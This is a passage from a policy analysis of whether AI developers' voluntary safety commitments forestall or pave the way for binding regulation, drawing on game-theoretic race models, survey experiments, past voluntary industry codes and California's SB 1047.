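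Developers can benefit from regulation even when they have no rival to hurt. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, so each is tempted to leave spending on safety to the other. Suitable legal minimums for both can make the product safer and both companies better off, because each can count on the other's effort. A weak minimum for the adapting company alone can make the product less safe, as it does for two of the three uses in one numerical example, because the original developer may cut its effort, knowing that its partner must make up the difference.

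The forestalling and signalling models predict different lobbying. A company that volunteers precautions to forestall a law would prefer no law, whereas one that is signalling wants the law and may campaign for it. Denicolò mentions the oil company Arco, which supported stricter Californian petrol rules after developing a cleaner fuel. A company's lobbying is more informative than the order of events, because when a law follows voluntary action, the company may have invited it, tried and failed to forestall it, or succeeded in weakening it.

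### Pledges with penalties in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether pledges can work better than rules that apply to everyone. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize. At each step they can work safely, or they can work faster and more cheaply but with a higher chance of a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

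If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as quickly, but keep it only if there is no disaster. Unsafe work is therefore better for the pair when the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*. Each developer is tempted to work unsafely at higher risks too, up to 1 − 1/(3*s*), because it would also beat a safe rival to the prize. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 percent and about 78 percent. The developers need outside pressure only between the two, because below the first they do better by taking the risk and above the second they choose safety on their own.

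A penalty for all unsafe work helps in the middle range of risk, but an effective one also discourages risks in the lowest range that the model counts as worth taking. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing how great the risk is. Han and colleagues instead let developers pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect if both developers make it, and a rival or an outside institution can then slow down a developer that breaks it. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but it gains no head start, because rivals that were willing to pledge will also work unsafely against it.

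Han and colleagues calculate which strategies would spread if developers copied the more successful ones. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to pledge and race ahead. When it is intermediate, pledging reduces unsafe work, and it does better than blanket penalties if punishment is not very efficient. However, if a punisher loses as much as the cheat it punishes, some developers pledge and then break their word.

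These results support pledges that firms make voluntarily but are then compelled to keep. The Seoul commitments lack the penalty that makes this scheme work. The model also has no legislature, so it can show when enforceable pledges would be good policy but not whether unenforceable ones lead to law. Participation is a further difficulty. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021), which uses a separate model, finds that getting people to join an agreement matters as much as making them comply, and that rewarding compliance works better than punishing breaches if there is enough money for rewards.

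A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the race model harms only the developer that took the risk, which loses its own winnings. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people who had no share in the prize. Counting their losses would shrink the range in which unsafe work is worthwhile, perhaps to nothing, and blanket rules would look much better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also points out that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, although AI developers can cooperate by sharing safety tests or extraordinary profits.

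In a related experiment, people did not respond to risk quite as such models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a similar race with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants were no more cautious at 90 percent than at 60. In exploratory analyses of 338 players, participants were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when behind. The result gives some reason to doubt that a developer will keep a promise that holds it back while its rivals pull ahead, though laboratory players are not AI companies. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its commitment to pause.

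### How well the assumptions fit AI

The small number of frontier developers makes it easier, in one respect, to forestall a law. Each firm would like the others to do the work of preventing one, and Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting together can forestall a law in some situations where firms acting separately cannot. Companies that can meet at a summit and sign the same text are fairly well placed to act together. But a single developer that stays out could cause an accident that revives demand for a law, even if the others have been careful.

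The assumption that promises are binding fits much less well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a system in which AI companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. They can also change the standards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found that 75 percent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not identify 64 percent of material changes on a strict standard, or 30 percent on a lenient one.

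In the invented example, a public that knew all this would discount the promises heavily, and they would probably fail to forestall regulation, but a public that did not know might accept 2 units, believing it had 6. Which case is closer to the truth depends on what voters and legislators believe. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, tests such reactions in environmental policy.

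In the example, uncertainty about harm changes how much people value each unit of precaution. If they think a unit is worth only 0.5 instead of 2, the whole law is worth 5 to them and costs 8 to win, so they will not campaign and companies have no need to volunteer anything. If an accident then convinces them that a unit is worth 4, companies must volunteer 8 units to stop a campaign. Promises and bills would both become more common after the accident, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts, even though companies made the promises to prevent the bills.

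The public may also learn the true value too late. Han and colleagues cite an old problem in technology policy, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. In the forestalling model, consumers know how much pollution harms them when they decide whether to campaign. But people deciding whether to campaign for an AI law have to guess at harms that may not have happened yet, and they get much of their information from the companies the law would regulate.

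## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens support for regulation

Survey experiments can test whether people lose interest in a law when companies act voluntarily, as the forestalling model assumes. Most are about environmental problems. Nobody appears to have run one that varies what people learn about AI companies' safety commitments, so conclusions about AI have to rest on analogy and opinion surveys.

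### When a whole industry acts

Malhotra and colleagues provide the clearest experimental support for the substitution argument. They surveyed members of the public, government officials, and affiliates of the bird conservation group Audubon, who stood in for environmental activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues. Respondents rated their support for a strict law, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink, on a 100-point scale. They then read about voluntary action by companies on the same problem and rated the law again.

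The researchers varied the share of the industry that took part in the voluntary action (its breadth) and how far the action went beyond what the law required (its depth). For example, some respondents read that the whole industry had made a modest change, and others read that a few companies had made a large one. Support for the strict law fell sharply in all three groups when the whole industry took part.

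| Group | Respondents | Average support before | Average support after industry-wide action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2,374 | 69 | About 49 if the action was deep, 55 if it was shallow |
| General public | 1,708 | 50 | 39 to 40 |
| Government officials | 1,531 (two samples) | 39 | 28 to 30 |

When only part of the industry acted, support fell by just 2 to 3 points among the Audubon affiliates and the public, even if the companies involved had gone well beyond the law. When the whole industry acted, support among the Audubon affiliates fell by 6 points more if the action was deep, but depth made almost no difference to the public's support.

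The forestalling model does not predict this pattern, because in that model people care about the total amount of precaution. Large efforts by a few companies could therefore stop a campaign as effectively as small efforts by all of them. In a summary published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the researchers suggest that people may care more about participation because only an industry-wide effort is a true substitute for public regulation. They conclude that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

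People who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researchers expect it. That probably explains little of the fall in support, because respondents who read about narrow action also answered twice and hardly changed their answers. A more important limitation is that the question was about a strict law. An Audubon affiliate whose support for a total ban dropped from 69 to 49 might still have wanted a milder rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence that voluntary action can weaken a law than that it can prevent one.

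### Smaller effects in later experiments

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) found much weaker effects. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the criteria investors often use to assess corporate responsibility. The researchers ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population, and used real company pledges and the kinds of regulation then under debate.

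In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a bill to introduce deposits on plastic bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. Kim and colleagues also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported the bill and others that it opposed it. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

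The researchers designed the second experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, because the issue was less familiar and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, along with supporting material from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose slightly, by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups and about 5 when they compared the same people before and after.

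These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies and narrow action barely moved opinion in the earlier study either. But the two studies conflict on industry-wide action. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, compared with 10 or 11 points among the public in the original study.

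The later study is probably the better guide to public opinion, because Kim and colleagues registered their plans in advance and used a sample large enough to detect small effects. But they did not repeat the experiments on activists and officials, so the original result for those two groups has been neither confirmed nor overturned. A fall in their support could matter more than an equal fall among the public, because activists do much of the campaigning for new laws and officials help write and apply them.

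Kim and colleagues also looked for reasons the overall effect was so small. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief that tended to go with more support for regulation. These participants were also more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which tended to go with less support. The two reactions partly cancelled out. If the same is true of AI, a developer that publishes a safety framework while openly fighting a bill may weaken support more than Walmart did, because people won't infer that it welcomes regulation. The Coca-Cola experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the company's stated opposition was no more persuasive to people who knew about its pledges.

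Voluntary action can also persuade people that a problem deserves a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied whether a company's adoption of a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, changed support for making it compulsory. In their two studies, company announcements could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. This is close to codification, the route from practice to law that Karnofsky and METR hoped for. A pledge to stop using a product may increase support for a law requiring exactly that more than for a stricter one, which could explain part of the difference from the results of Malhotra and colleagues.

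### Credible promises and accusations of greenwashing

In November 2020, Switzerland voted on whether to make Swiss companies liable for breaches of human rights and environmental standards abroad. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, used the debate for a survey experiment with 1,564 people. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Information about corporate self-regulation reduced this support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. The team's later project summary for NRP 73, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, states that voluntary measures can lower support for regulation if companies commit to external audits and keep cooperating across sectors.

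The proposal won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because only nine of the 26 cantons backed it, as Peter reported in *No liability regulations for Swiss multinationals* (2021). The campaign could have changed minds for many other reasons, so the drop from 60 percent in the survey to 50.7 percent at the ballot box is not evidence that voluntary initiatives weakened support. But in a vote this close, even an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found could change the outcome. Losing one more percentage point would have cost the proposal its popular majority as well.

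If credible promises weaken support for regulation, support might recover once people learn the promises are hollow. Kolcava (2022) tested this in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* with 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. A third read about the same efforts, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

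People who had read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who had read the neutral text. They were also more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. But their support for strict legislation and for compulsory reporting did not differ significantly from that of the neutral group. Kolcava also compared them with people who had read only about the voluntary efforts. Support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher among those who had read the accusation, but this difference was only marginally significant.

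The effects differed between left and right, which the averages don't show. Respondents on the left became less supportive of government intervention when they read about voluntary efforts, and the accusation at most reversed that drop. On the right, support rose a little after the voluntary efforts and more clearly after the accusation. Kolcava suggests that many on the left already wanted regulation and suspected greenwashing, so they learned little from the article.

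This is evidence that exposing safety-washing by AI developers will not by itself create public demand for a law. Showing that a developer has broken its promises may damage its reputation without changing anyone's mind about regulation. Kolcava concludes that organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, is a more promising way to hold companies to account than waiting for public opinion to shift. A campaign could still use a broken promise to persuade legislators directly.

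Swiss respondents did not seem to regard voluntary action and law as alternatives. *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,941 respondents chose between pairs of invented policies on either pesticides or investments that damage the climate. The policies' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature added to a policy's appeal.

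Respondents chose policies designed by companies alone 32 percent of the time, those designed by parliament alone 43 percent of the time, and those designed by companies, parliament and campaign groups together about 65 percent of the time. A public progress report made a policy 13 percentage points more popular than a confidential one. A promise of binding regulation by 2025 if companies missed their target added 18 points compared with no such promise, while a deadline of 2045 added 5.

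This kind of threat resembles the automatic triggers that Bengio and colleagues proposed, except that it takes effect when companies miss a target rather than when AI reaches a capability. AI developers' frameworks contain no such threat, and few have had an outside audit. Adding audits would probably make the frameworks more effective. Based on the Swiss findings, however, audited frameworks might also reduce support for law more than unaudited ones, so people who want both better commitments and binding regulation may face a trade-off. Setting a date for the law to take over if the commitments fail would avoid much of this problem, because the law would no longer depend on continued public demand.

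### Public opinion on AI regulation

The closest large experiment on AI measured who people think should be in charge, not how they react to companies' promises. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and worked at the national or international level.

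Across the seven countries, respondents slightly preferred government regulation of AI to self-regulation by firms. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, roughly four times the effect of putting governments in charge. Respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred government regulation, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents as a whole had no clear preference about who should regulate AI in the workplace.

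Voluntary commitments could therefore weaken support for a law to some extent. If people care mainly about safety and less about who provides it, a promise that convinced them they were safe could satisfy many of them. However, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when respondents rated each proposal separately, and people in all seven countries strongly agreed that AI needs regulation. None of the proposals dealt with the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks are meant to address, and people might care more about who is in charge of managing those risks.

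American polls that ask about companies and government directly have found much larger margins. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a poll of US voters, published in June, in which respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, which is a reason to look closely at its wording, but the question about review did offer voters a voluntary alternative to a legal requirement.

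Voters were less keen on the strictest measures when offered a milder law instead. According to *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's online account of the same poll, they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 percent to 21. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 percent to 38 when voters could choose standards instead. A moderate law may therefore draw more support away from a ban than a voluntary promise would, although the poll did not compare the two directly.

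It is harder to establish whether demand for AI rules fell as commitments spread. In August 2023, a month before the first safety framework, the same institute found that 56 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not, while 82 percent said they did not trust technology executives to regulate it, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Several leading companies had already made voluntary promises to the White House that July, so the poll is not quite a baseline from before any commitments.

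A later poll, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, found that 80 percent preferred mandated safety measures when choosing among four broad approaches. The difference between this figure and the 65 percent of June 2026 does not show that support fell, because the questions were different. In another question from the 2026 poll, 78 percent chose mandatory standards over no regulation, and 8 percent chose no regulation.

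These polls show no collapse in demand for regulation, since large majorities still wanted binding rules almost three years after the first framework. That counts against a strong version of the substitution argument, in which promises satisfy the public, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which they only reduce demand for law. AI became far more capable over the same period, which probably made people more worried about it. That worry could have offset any drop in demand caused by the commitments, leaving the polls much the same.

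Distrust of the companies may also have limited the effect of their promises. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, in which only 9.1 percent thought AI companies propose regulations for their own industry primarily to protect the public. The question was about proposed regulations, not safety frameworks, but people who distrust one are unlikely to trust the other. If credibility matters as much as it did in the Swiss experiment, most Americans would not stop supporting a law because a developer had promised to be careful.

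It is less clear that greater trust would change this. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 US survey and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, such as slowing development or banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. The questions differ, and a person may well accept that AI needs some regulation while opposing a ban. Neither finding shows that trust causes opposition, since people who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies.

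### How far the experiments apply to AI

Participants in these experiments usually answer within minutes of reading a short text, and their answers have no consequences. The effect might fade within a week, or grow if companies repeated the message for years. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) comes closer to testing a real decision. Researchers offered people in Switzerland a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a referendum on a climate law, then measured their political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for the law and may have increased it slightly, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. But these participants were acting themselves, which may affect them differently from hearing that a company has acted.

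Participants in the environmental experiments also read about problems they could picture and precautions whose benefits they could roughly judge. A promise that shops will use less plastic is easy to understand, but few people could say how much safer they are because a developer has promised to secure its model weights before a model crosses a tripwire. They may ignore such a promise because it means little to them, or judge it by simpler clues, such as how many companies have signed. If they do the latter, broad participation would matter even more for AI than it did for plastic packaging.

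More AI companies have signed voluntary commitments than have carried them out. Several of the original Seoul signatories, for example, still had not published a safety framework at the end of 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies had disclosed, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than poor security.

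The industry's efforts look fairly broad on paper but are uneven in practice. Work by Malhotra and colleagues suggests that the public would respond to the breadth and largely overlook the lack of depth, provided it believed that the whole industry was taking part. That would have been hard to believe for most of the period from 2023 to mid-2026, because some developers had no framework at all. Companies came much closer to industry-wide signing with the White House accord of September 2026. The polls that found strong support for binding rules date from June, too early to measure whether the accord changed public opinion.

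Even precise data on public opinion would be little help in predicting how legislators will decide on AI bills. Legislators hear from lobbyists, colleagues and expert advisers, often over many months, and may know far more about safety frameworks than the average voter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. The fall of 9 to 11 points among officials in the earlier study suggests that voluntary action can sway policymakers too, but those officials were answering a survey about the environment, with no lobbyists or voters to satisfy.

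A more useful experiment would show legislators and their staff a realistic AI bill, and vary how many developers had made safety commitments and whether outsiders had audited them. It would also need to measure support for several kinds of law, since a commitment that weakened support for licensing might strengthen support for requiring developers to publish and follow a framework.

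## Voluntary codes in other industries and the laws that followed or did not

Chemical makers, German heavy industry, European carmakers and social media companies all adopted voluntary codes while governments were considering laws. Unlike public opinion surveys, these cases show what legislators and regulators did, but none of the industries closely resembles AI.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

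In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act made factories report their releases of more than 320 toxic chemicals every year, and the public could read the figures in a national database, the Toxics Release Inventory, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994). The law came three years before the chemical industry's best-known voluntary code.

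Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices, none of which specified how much pollution a company could emit. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

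King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not detectably reduce its members' emissions. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and emissions fell faster after 1990, but only among non-members.

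It is much less clear that Responsible Care forestalled a law. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in November 1990, barely a year after the programme began, to add controls on 189 hazardous air pollutants. But it did not overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main statute on the safety of chemicals themselves, until 2016. King and Lenox studied emissions, not legislation, so their results do not show whether the programme contributed to that delay.

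### The 33/50 programme and softer enforcement

The first figures in the Toxics Release Inventory embarrassed several large companies. Monsanto, one of the biggest polluters, pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Campaigners then bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* listing the worst offenders, and companies that featured prominently went to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with promises of their own.

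In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme that asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Each company chose its own pledge and could abandon it without penalty. About 1,300 of some 10,000 eligible companies joined, but they accounted for more than 60 percent of the releases.

Releases halved by 1994, a year early, according to the programme's final record (EPA 1999). Of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure against 1988, 593 met or exceeded them. This may be the best answer to the AI standards specialist who asked for any industry in which voluntary practices had improved quickly within five years. But it is hard to know how much of the improvement the programme caused. According to *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 review by GAO, the congressional audit office, 40 percent of the reductions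 up to that point predated the programme, and 26 percent came from companies that never joined. Two of the chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already forcing companies to give them up.

Later estimates of the programme's effect on pollution differ. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced companies' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 facilities and found that those that made their own commitments did not reduce releases more than those that made none. All the facilities belonged to participating companies, so the comparison could miss improvements that a company made at every facility.

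Innes and Sam also found that participation reduced enforcement of existing law, although the EPA had said that participants would get no such relief. By 1995, participation had lowered a facility's chance of a Clean Air Act inspection in a given year by about 26 percent, and its chance of enforcement action by 44 percent, after allowing for differences in how much the facilities polluted. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, as one would expect if they hoped for gentler treatment.

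The earlier article in Resources found no sign of favouritism. Eight of the 23 companies the EPA fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993 were participants, and those eight received the highest fines. That is a small sample from one year, under a different statute, so the later study is better evidence. Innes and Sam regard lighter enforcement as a reasonable reward for companies that cut pollution. But if Vidovic and Khanna are right that commitments made little difference, regulators gave up some oversight and got little in return.

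### The German climate declaration

German industry and government began discussing a voluntary climate agreement in 1990, but the talks soon slowed. In December 1994, with an international climate conference due in Berlin the following spring, the government threatened to tax carbon and energy and to regulate the use of waste heat. In March 1995, fifteen industry associations published a declaration offering to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by "up to" 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005.

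The European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study of the declaration, lists avoiding the tax and the ordinance among companies' main reasons for taking part. Some associations hesitated because they feared ending up with both an agreement and a tax.

The first version of German industry's climate declaration had no monitoring. After heavy criticism, the associations issued a second in 1996, which dropped the words "up to", changed the base year to 1990 and appointed a research institute to check the results. The targets were still easy to meet. People involved told the European Environment Agency that associations had often chosen them for that reason. The closure of old factories in eastern Germany was also reducing emissions anyway. Kübler calculated in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* (1998) that industry had already met most of its 2005 commitments by 1994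 and 1995.

Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, tested whether the cement industry had promised anything new. They chose cement because it was the only industry with enough data from before the declaration. Between 1974 and 1995, the fuel needed to make a kilogram of cement fell by an average of 0.63 percent a year. When they extended this trend to 2005, the result almost exactly matched the industry's target. Cement makers had apparently promised only what they would have done anyway.

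Helmut Kohl's government did not introduce the tax, and for a few years the declaration looked like a complete success for industry. Then the Social Democrats and Greens won power in 1998. Their energy tax took effect on 1 April 1999, with further increases scheduled each year until 2003 (IEA's *Ecological Tax Reform*). They did not need to show that the declaration had failed, and they also wanted the tax because most of the revenue would pay for lower payroll taxes, according to AICGS (2011), a research institute on German affairs.

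Industry still got concessions for its promises. Manufacturers that used a lot of electricity paid as little as a fifth of the full tax rate on some of it. In November 2000 the associations raised their target to a 28 percent cut by 2005, and the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax, according to the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*.

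This is the strongest of the older cases for the substitution argument, since a government named the measures it was considering and held them back when industry made promises. Even so, the tax was delayed by only about four years. The promises may have caused only part of that delay, because politicians had been negotiating over such a tax for a decade and Kohl's government might not have passed it in 1995 anyway.

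### Two European codes that ended in law

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, committed to cutting the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. It did so under pressure from EU institutions that wanted an average of no more than 120 grams. The European Commission accepted the offer but announced that it would propose a law if the carmakers failed or made too little progress.

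Annual government measurements showed that the average was falling too slowly. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and in 2008 the average new car still emitted more than 150 grams. Regulation 443/2009 set a binding average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and carmakers that exceeded their limits had to pay for every excess gram. The agreement had probably postponed a law by several years, but it also gave legislators a measure they could use, because the regulation limited the same quantity that carmakers had promised to reduce.

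The Commission took a similar approach to false information online. In April 2018 it called on internet platforms to write a code of practice and warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent and act against fake accounts, but the code contained few ways to measure success. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and criticised the lack of common definitions and indicators.

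The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In July 2025 a stronger version of the code became a recognised code of conduct under the act. Joining is still voluntary, and Twitter left in 2023. But platforms can use the code to help show that they are meeting their legal duties, much as AI developers can use the EU's AI code of practice. The act also covers illegal goods, advertising and many other matters, so disappointment with the code was at most one of the reasons for the act.

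### What separated the cases

| Code | Target and deadline | Threat of law | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989 | None for the industry | General pressure after Bhopal | Disclosure law in 1986; stricter air pollution law in 1990 |
| 33/50, 1991 | 50 percent cut by 1995 | Air pollution law already in force | No new law; fewer inspections of participants |
| German declaration, 1995 | 20 percent cut by 2005, close to existing trends | Energy tax and waste heat ordinance | Energy tax in 1999, after a change of government |
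| Carmakers' agreement, 1998 | 140 grams by 2008, well below existing levels | Commission's stated plan to legislate | Binding limit in 2009 |
| Disinformation code, 2018 | Few measures of success | Commission's warning | Digital Services Act in 2022 |

The German declaration had a measurable target and a deadline, but these did not by themselves lead to law. German industry could hardly miss its target, whereas the carmakers' target was difficult enough that they publicly failed to meet it. Companies that want to avoid a law have every reason to choose targets they are sure to meet, which is a problem for anyone who hopes voluntary targets will lead to regulation. The disinformation code suggests one way around this problem. The Commission found the code inadequate without a missed target, because it treated the lack of good evidence as a failing in itself.

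A threat of law also mattered only if someone was prepared to carry it out. The German government had said it would not hesitate to use "regulatory and fiscal instruments" if industry did little more than business as usual. Several research institutes concluded that industry was doing roughly that, but the tax came only under a different government. The Commission, by contrast, did propose the car law it had threatened.

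King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that Joseph Rees considered highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute passed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Law and self-regulation supported each other in this industry, and the code probably worked better because a public authority could punish companies that ignored it.

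The American chemical cases also count against the idea that companies must try out a practice before legislators can require it, which Wildeford considers crucial for AI. Congress made factories disclose their emissions before Responsible Care or 33/50 existed. Researchers could judge the two programmes only because of this law, and King and Lenox think a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The carmakers' voluntary period produced something useful, but legislators could have started measuring emissions without it.

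Five cases are too few to show how often voluntary codes lead to law. Böhringer and Frondel cite a count of more than 350 voluntary environmental schemes in OECD countries, and Germany alone had about 60 by the mid-1990s. The cases here are well known partly because they ended in obvious success or failure, and a larger sample might look different. Conditions that fit five outcomes are also easy to find when the outcomes are already known. Like the AI laws, these cases have no control group.

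### How AI safety frameworks compare

AI safety frameworks have no numerical measure like the grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in the carmakers' agreement. Their tripwires depend on judgements such as whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and their protections are mostly practices that each company designs and assesses for itself. In this respect they resemble Responsible Care more than the carmakers' agreement. A test like the one for cement would also be difficult, because developers published little about their precautions before they made their promises. Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their model weights, so they may have promised some things they would have done anyway.

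If-then commitments also lack a deadline. Karnofsky valued their conditional form as a compromise, but it means there is never a date on which outsiders can say that a company has missed its commitment. The Seoul commitments did include one promise with a date, to publish a framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and at least six of the original signatories missed it without penalty.

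The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the first frameworks appeared, so developers there faced a credible prospect of binding rules, which the Commission would be able to enforce. In the United States, no federal agency had the power to inspect a developer's framework or punish a breach of it, and the most serious threats of legislation came from the states. Judging by the older cases, frameworks were more likely to influence legislation in the EU than in Congress, where nobody had committed to act if the frameworks failed.

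The 33/50 programme suggests a different risk in places that do pass AI laws. A regulator with a small staff may look less closely at companies that have made extra voluntary promises, as American inspectors apparently did. That could be sensible if those companies are safer, but the regulator would need independent evidence that they are, and inspecting them less often would give it less of that evidence.

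## The defeat of California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then Anthropic's framework was a year old and the Seoul commitments were four months old, so both sides could cite companies' promises. Many of the letters from both sides are public.

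### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. That computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

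Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, and follow it. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and its tests for dangerous models, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was complying. It also had to state when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which meant halting training and switching off every copy of the model under its control.

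After training a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. This resembles the duty to wait in an if-then commitment, except that a court, not the company, would have made the final decision on whether the risk was acceptable.

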